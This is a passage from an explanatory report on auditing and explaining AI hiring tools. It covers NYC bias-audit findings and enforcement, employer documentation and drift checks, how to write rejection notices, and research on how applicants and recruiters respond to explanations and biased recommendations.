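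A search for every audit published up to November 2024 took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company that had posted the audit. Most audits also lacked version numbers, which made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next.

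The most damaging problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If another 100 people had applied to the call centre without stating their group, and all belonged to the second group, that group's selection rate could be anything from 16% (if none had passed) to 36% (if all had), and the impact ratio anything from 0.48 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that the true ratio could be below 0.80 for 70% of the published ratios. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

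An earlier search, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found only 13 distinct audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the absence of an audit does not prove a violation. The paper's title refers to this loophole. Wright and colleagues also point out that the law's bias audits measure only one kind of bias, against a narrow set of groups.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCWP had received two complaints in two years, which may partly reflect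 that the city's helpline correctly routed only 3 of 12 test calls about the law. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and plans more proactive reviews.

The categories in these audits may also need a new legal basis. The law takes them from a workforce report that large employers file with the federal government, and in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, examining how the tools worked as well as their results. It published its findings in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal data than they needed, or guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator considered such guesses too inaccurate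 for monitoring bias.

A simple calculation supports that view. Rottman and colleagues' software, which guessed ethnicity from names and video stills, had an error rate of 13%. If software misclassified 13% of each call-centre group, the true ratio of 0.60 would appear as 0.70. Employers should ask applicants which group they belong to, make answering voluntary, and keep the answers from the people and software that score them.

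### The file an employer should be able to produce

An employer that buys a published bias audit has evidence about selection rates and very little else. It should keep its own file on each model, which at the call centre would contain the following:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Job analysis | What agents do, which abilities they need, who studied the job and when |
| Predictor list | What each predictor measures, why the job needs it, and how far groups differ on it |
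| Validation results | Sample size, criterion, validity with its interval, and tests for predictive bias |
| Comparison with simpler models | Validity and impact ratios of a regression and a GAM on the same people |
| Selection rates | Pass counts by group at every stage, at the cut-off the company used, with the number of people whose group is unknown |
| Version history | The model, cut-off and instructions in use on each date, and who approved each change |
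| Drift checks | Regular comparisons of inputs, scores and outcomes with those in the validation study |

The comparison with simpler models should include group differences because two models with the same validity can have different impact ratios. An employer that finds a simpler model with equal validity and smaller group differences has good reason to switch to it.

Drift is a gradual change in the applicants, the job or the data that makes a model less accurate. Changes in the inputs can be detected quickly. With 1,000 applicants, the average score has a standard error of about 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 would be obvious. A loss of validity takes much longer to detect. If the company hires 100 people a year, a validity correlation measured on one year's hires has a margin of error of about 0.18, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.15 could go unnoticed. The company should investigate any change in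 the inputs or the job without waiting for a measured fall in validity.

Vendors can also change a model without telling anyone. The company can detect this by keeping 200 old applications and scoring them again every month. If the model is a fixed formula, each application's score should stay the same. If an LLM produces the scores, the company should average several runs and look for changes larger than the usual variation.

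The employer can't do most of this without the vendor's help, so it should secure that help before it signs a contract. The contract should let the employer, or an independent auditor, run altered applications through the model, which the tests of explanations also require. It should also give the employer individual scores and group results for its own applicants, separate from other customers' data. It should require the vendor to disclose any adjustment it has made to reduce group differences, give notice before changing the model, and keep each old version available for as long as an applicant could bring a claim. These rights should continue after the contract ends, because a lawsuit may begin after the employer has changed vendors.

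## Giving reasons to applicants and reviewing decisions

A validation report and a table of selection rates may satisfy a regulator, but a rejected applicant usually sees only a short message. To make that message useful, the company has to turn the model's figures into reasons and give the applicant a way to challenge them.

### Two notices for the same applicant

The call centre can write a notice straight from its points card, which gives 5 points per standard deviation on the simulated call, 4 on the interview and 2 on the questionnaire:

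> We cannot offer you a job as a call-centre agent. You scored 2.4 points, and the lowest score we accepted was 8.6. You scored 4.0 points for your simulated call (0.8 × 5), -2.0 for your interview (-0.5 × 4) and 0.4 for your questionnaire (0.2 × 2). An average result scores 0. The main reason for our decision was your interview. Applicants who only just passed scored about 3.1 points for theirs. With your other two results, you needed 4.2 points for your interview, and about one applicant in seven scored that many. If a result looks wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, you can reply to this email. On request, we will send you the interviewers' notes and the recording of your call.

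Now suppose the company had used the model with an interaction between the call and the interview, and could see only its scores. The notice would have to rely on SHAP values and a counterfactual:

> We cannot offer you a job as a call-centre agent. Our software gave you a score of 0.08, and the lowest score we accepted was 0.46. Compared with the average applicant, your simulated call raised your score by about 0.18, your interview lowered it by about 0.12 and your questionnaire raised it by about 0.02. These figures are estimates from a second program, and they do not show how much a better result would have added. We also rescored your application, raising only your interview rating. You would have passed with a rating that about one applicant in five achieved.

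It would end with the same offer of a review. Both notices cite the interview, but the applicant can do different things with each.

| What the applicant wants to do | Points card | Opaque model with SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Check the score | Can recalculate every term | Can add up the three figures, but any three that total 0.08 would look right |
| Correct a result | Can work out whether the correction changes the decision | Has to ask the company to rescore the application |
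| Object to the rule | Can see how much each predictor counts for everyone | Can see only how much each predictor counted in their own case |

Suppose the company had entered someone else's interview rating, and the applicant's real rating was 0.9. On the points card, the interview would earn 3.6 points and the total would be 8.0, which is still too low. The applicant can work this out without help. Under the opaque model, the corrected score would be 0.47, which is high enough for a job. An applicant who ignored the warning and scaled up the SHAP value for the interview would get 0.42 instead, and might see no point in replying.

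Neither notice explains why the interviewers gave a rating of -0.5. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's October draft, argues that an applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience and it wanted twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred. The call centre should add a sentence from the interviewers' notes, such as "You described the customer's complaint but not what you did about it."

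### Which comparison to use

The first notice compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and in that comparison the interview accounts for 5.1 of the 6.2 missing points. A comparison with the average applicant would rank the simulated call first among the reasons for rejection, which makes no sense because the call was a strength.

Listing only the terms that lowered the score doesn't solve the problem. For example, another applicant got 0.1 on the simulated call, -0.1 in the interview and 0 on the questionnaire. Compared with the average applicant, the interview is the only weakness. Compared with people who only just passed, this applicant lost 4.3 points on the call and 3.5 on the interview, so the call would be listed first. Someone with average results on everything would have three terms of 0 and so would be given no reason, despite falling 8.6 points short.

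The average is the right comparison for explaining a score, such as why it was higher than a friend's. A rejected applicant is asking about the decision, so the notice should compare them with people who only just passed the cut-off. That comparison also uses an average, and some of those people had poor interviews and excellent calls, so the notice should not present 3.1 points as a requirement.

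The same choice arises with SHAP. An applicant with results of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.32 would score exactly 0.46 on the opaque model. With that person as the baseline, our applicant's SHAP values are -0.03 for the call, -0.34 for the interview and -0.01 for the questionnaire. These values explain the decision much better than the figures in the second notice, although a real company should average over many applicants near the cut-off instead of using just one.

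### How applicants react

Applicants seem to like getting reasons. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) reports a study with 921 responses to imagined job applications. The rejection came from an AI or a human recruiter, with or without an explanation that compared the applicant with other candidates on objective criteria. Explanations raised ratings of the outcome, the process and the personal treatment, and made people more willing to recommend the employer, whether the decision came from an AI or a human.

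These ratings don't show that applicants learned anything true. The paper extends a 2001 study by Gilliland and others, who ran two scenario experiments and a field experiment with rejection letters. In that study, attributing the rejection to a hiring freeze also made it seem fairer, though few applicants could have checked whether there was a freeze. An inaccurate explanation might therefore raise perceived fairness just as much as an accurate one. The newer study measured four outcomes, but not willingness to contest the decision. Greater perceived fairness could discourage an applicant from challenging a real mistake.

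Explanations before an interview have had weaker and sometimes negative effects. In an experiment reported in *Information as a double-edged sword* (Langer, König and Fitili, 2018), 120 students watched a video of an interview with a virtual character that reacted to the applicant's behaviour. More information made the employer seem more open and therefore more attractive, but it also directly made the employer less attractive, which cancelled out the gain.

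In *Spare me the details*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) then separated two kinds of information. They showed the same video to 124 German students, in four groups of 31. One group first read what the software analysed, such as eye contact and tone of voice. Another read why the employer used it, for example because it could help assess a candidate's fit for the job. The third group read both, and the fourth read neither.

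| Information given | Fairness (1 to 5) | Privacy concerns (1 to 7) | Attraction to the employer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.72 | 4.38 | 2.95 |
| What the software analyses | 2.31 | 5.07 | 2.63 |
| Why the employer uses it | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.06 |
| Both | 2.81 | 4.85 | 2.99 |

Students who read only what the software analysed had the most privacy concerns and gave the lowest fairness ratings. Overall, the three informed groups didn't find the employer more attractive or the process more transparent than the uninformed group did. The experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations.

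It is safer for an employer to explain what its software measures and why each predictor matters for the job than to keep quiet about how the software works. The students may have been right to dislike the software in the video, which inferred personality from faces and voices. A description of a simulated call might not put anyone off. If applicants object strongly once they know what the software measures, the employer should reconsider the predictor.

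### Whether explanations help recruiters catch mistakes

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review. An explanation ought to help the reviewer notice a wrong score.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people less likely to correct software's errors. The researchers gave 218 people six applicants' CVs, each with a suitability score from the software, and asked for their own scores. Three of the software's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations. People moved further from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, so they did notice a problem, but those who saw explanations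 stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who saw none. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. The researchers had expected explanations to expose the errors, and they suggest that explanations can instead persuade people that the output is good.

Explanations can also leave recruiters feeling better informed than they are. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard. The managers also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, so guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average.

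A summary of the model's ranking criteria reduced correct answers in every group, for example from 2.68 to 2.20 among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as moderate. Counterfactuals reduced correct answers from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers who rated their knowledge as low. A list of important features helped only those who rated their knowledge as high, raising their score from 1.98 to 3.35, but that group had started unusually low. Everyone saw the dashboard without explanations first, so tiredness may account for some of the falls. Even so, a vendor that reports only how much recruiters like its explanations has not shown that recruiters understand them.

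Explanations do not always increase trust. Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested biased hiring recommendations with and without counterfactual explanations and found no difference in how much people said they trusted the recommendations.

Recruiters can also follow a biased recommendation that comes with no explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each set. Each set had two qualified white candidates, two qualified candidates who were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and one unqualified candidate. For well-paid jobs, people who saw no recommendations chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled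 on that of real language models, it favoured white candidates 74% of the time and people did so 75% of the time.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation was obviously wrong, and the bias would have been visible only across many decisions. Most participants were not professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience did not seem to resist the bias any better. In some conditions, people who called the recommendations poor still changed their choices.

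Professionals have done little better. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fairer.

Human judgement can still improve results when recruiters do more than react to a recommendation. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's matches, and that more deliberation led to fairer lists. This comparison of gender fairness does not show that the recruiters found better employees.

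### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs time and information besides the score. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, found that people who looked at more of the information about candidates chose better ones. Reminding them of their responsibility, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, did not change that relationship. A warning on the screen is therefore a poor substitute for reading the file. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had about one minute per qualified candidate, but a reviewer at the call centre would need perhaps an hour to listen to the simulated call, read the interview notes and hear the applicant's objection. The reviewer should write down their own ratings before seeing the model's score or explanation.

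The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree with the system. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection bulletin, lists several mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means of overriding the system, and that explainable AI improves oversight. A junior recruiter who has to justify every reversal to a manager, but no agreements, will soon stop reversing decisions.

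A successful review does little for an applicant once the company has filled the job. The consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes telling applicants why they seem not to fit and letting them respond before the decision is final (Wilson, 2026, *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?*). With 900 likely rejections, the call centre could send its notices a week early and keep two or three of the 100 jobs open until it had finished the reviews. A company filling a single job would have to delay the hire, which is a much greater burden.

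A second opinion can also be unfair to applicants who don't ask for one. If interview ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a second interviewer who didn't know about the first rating of -0.5 would give our applicant at least 1.05, enough to pass on the points card, about 7% of the time. This could happen even if neither interviewer made a mistake. Always taking the higher rating would therefore give a second chance only to those who asked for a review. The company should average the two ratings unless the review finds an error in the first.

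The company can test its reviewers the way Hunsicker and colleagues tested their participants. It could copy 40 old applications, lower their scores, mix them in with real reviews and count how many the reviewers correct. If they corrected 30, their true rate of catching such errors would probably lie between 60% and 86%. The company could also compare reviewers who see explanations with reviewers who don't, and drop the explanations if they make reviewers miss more errors.

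### Gaming and trade secrets

Employers worry that applicants who know the reasons for a decision will game the test. Practising for the simulated call does little harm, since it also prepares applicants for the job. The questionnaire is more vulnerable to gaming because applicants can fake their answers.

Applicants who faked their answers and so raised their questionnaire score by one standard deviation would gain 2 points, and about 63 of the 1,000 applicants scored within 2 points below the cut-off. If faking made the questionnaire completely uninformative, the formula's validity would fall from 0.34 to 0.31. The company would then do better to drop the questionnaire, because validity without it would be 0.32.

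The notice is unlikely to cause much of this damage, because most applicants can already guess that an employer prefers conscientious people. It also arrives after they have taken the test, so it helps only those who apply again or see someone else's notice. To limit that advantage, the company can change the customer and the problem in the simulated call each year. A test that works only while applicants don't know what it measures will eventually fail anyway, because somebody will post the answer online.

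The trade-secret objection is stronger in principle, because the first notice reveals all three weights. But a competitor could do little with the numbers 5, 4 and 2, which come from one company's tests, job and supervisors. The interview questions and the rules for rating answers are more valuable, and the notice doesn't include them. A company that still wanted to hide the weights could leave out the multiplications and report only the points. The applicant could still see that the interview was the problem, but couldn't work out the effect of a correction. An independent reviewer should then be able to see the full calculation. In the EU, a regulator or court may decide how much of it the applicant can see.

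### Whether interviewers explain themselves any better

Demanding accurate reasons from a model may seem unfair when people often can't give them for their own decisions. The research that Phillips and colleagues reviewed suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and that irrelevant information affects their judgements without their noticing. Experts may have particular trouble explaining their decisions, because practice makes their thinking more automatic. Having to put a judgement into words can also make it less accurate. Most of these studies were not about hiring, but there is no obvious reason why interviewers would be different.

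But Phillips and colleagues also found that people can tell better than chance how likely one of their own decisions is to be right. An interviewer's "I wasn't sure about this one" may therefore be more informative than the reasons that follow it, and the company could use such doubts to choose which applications to review.

There are still good reasons to expect more of a model than of an interviewer. The company can test the reasons given for a model's decision more easily, because it can rescore an application with one result changed but can't make an interviewer meet the same applicant again with no memory of the first meeting. A mistake in the model also affects all 1,000 applicants, while different interviewers tend to make different mistakes.

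At the call centre, the two kinds of explanation also depend on each other. The points card shows exactly how an interview rating of -0.5 led to a rejection, but interviewers gave that rating. They should therefore rate each answer separately on a written scale and note at the time what the applicant said. An applicant who disputes the rating, or a reviewer who doubts it, can then compare the notes with a recording of the interview instead of relying on the interviewers' memory of why they gave it.
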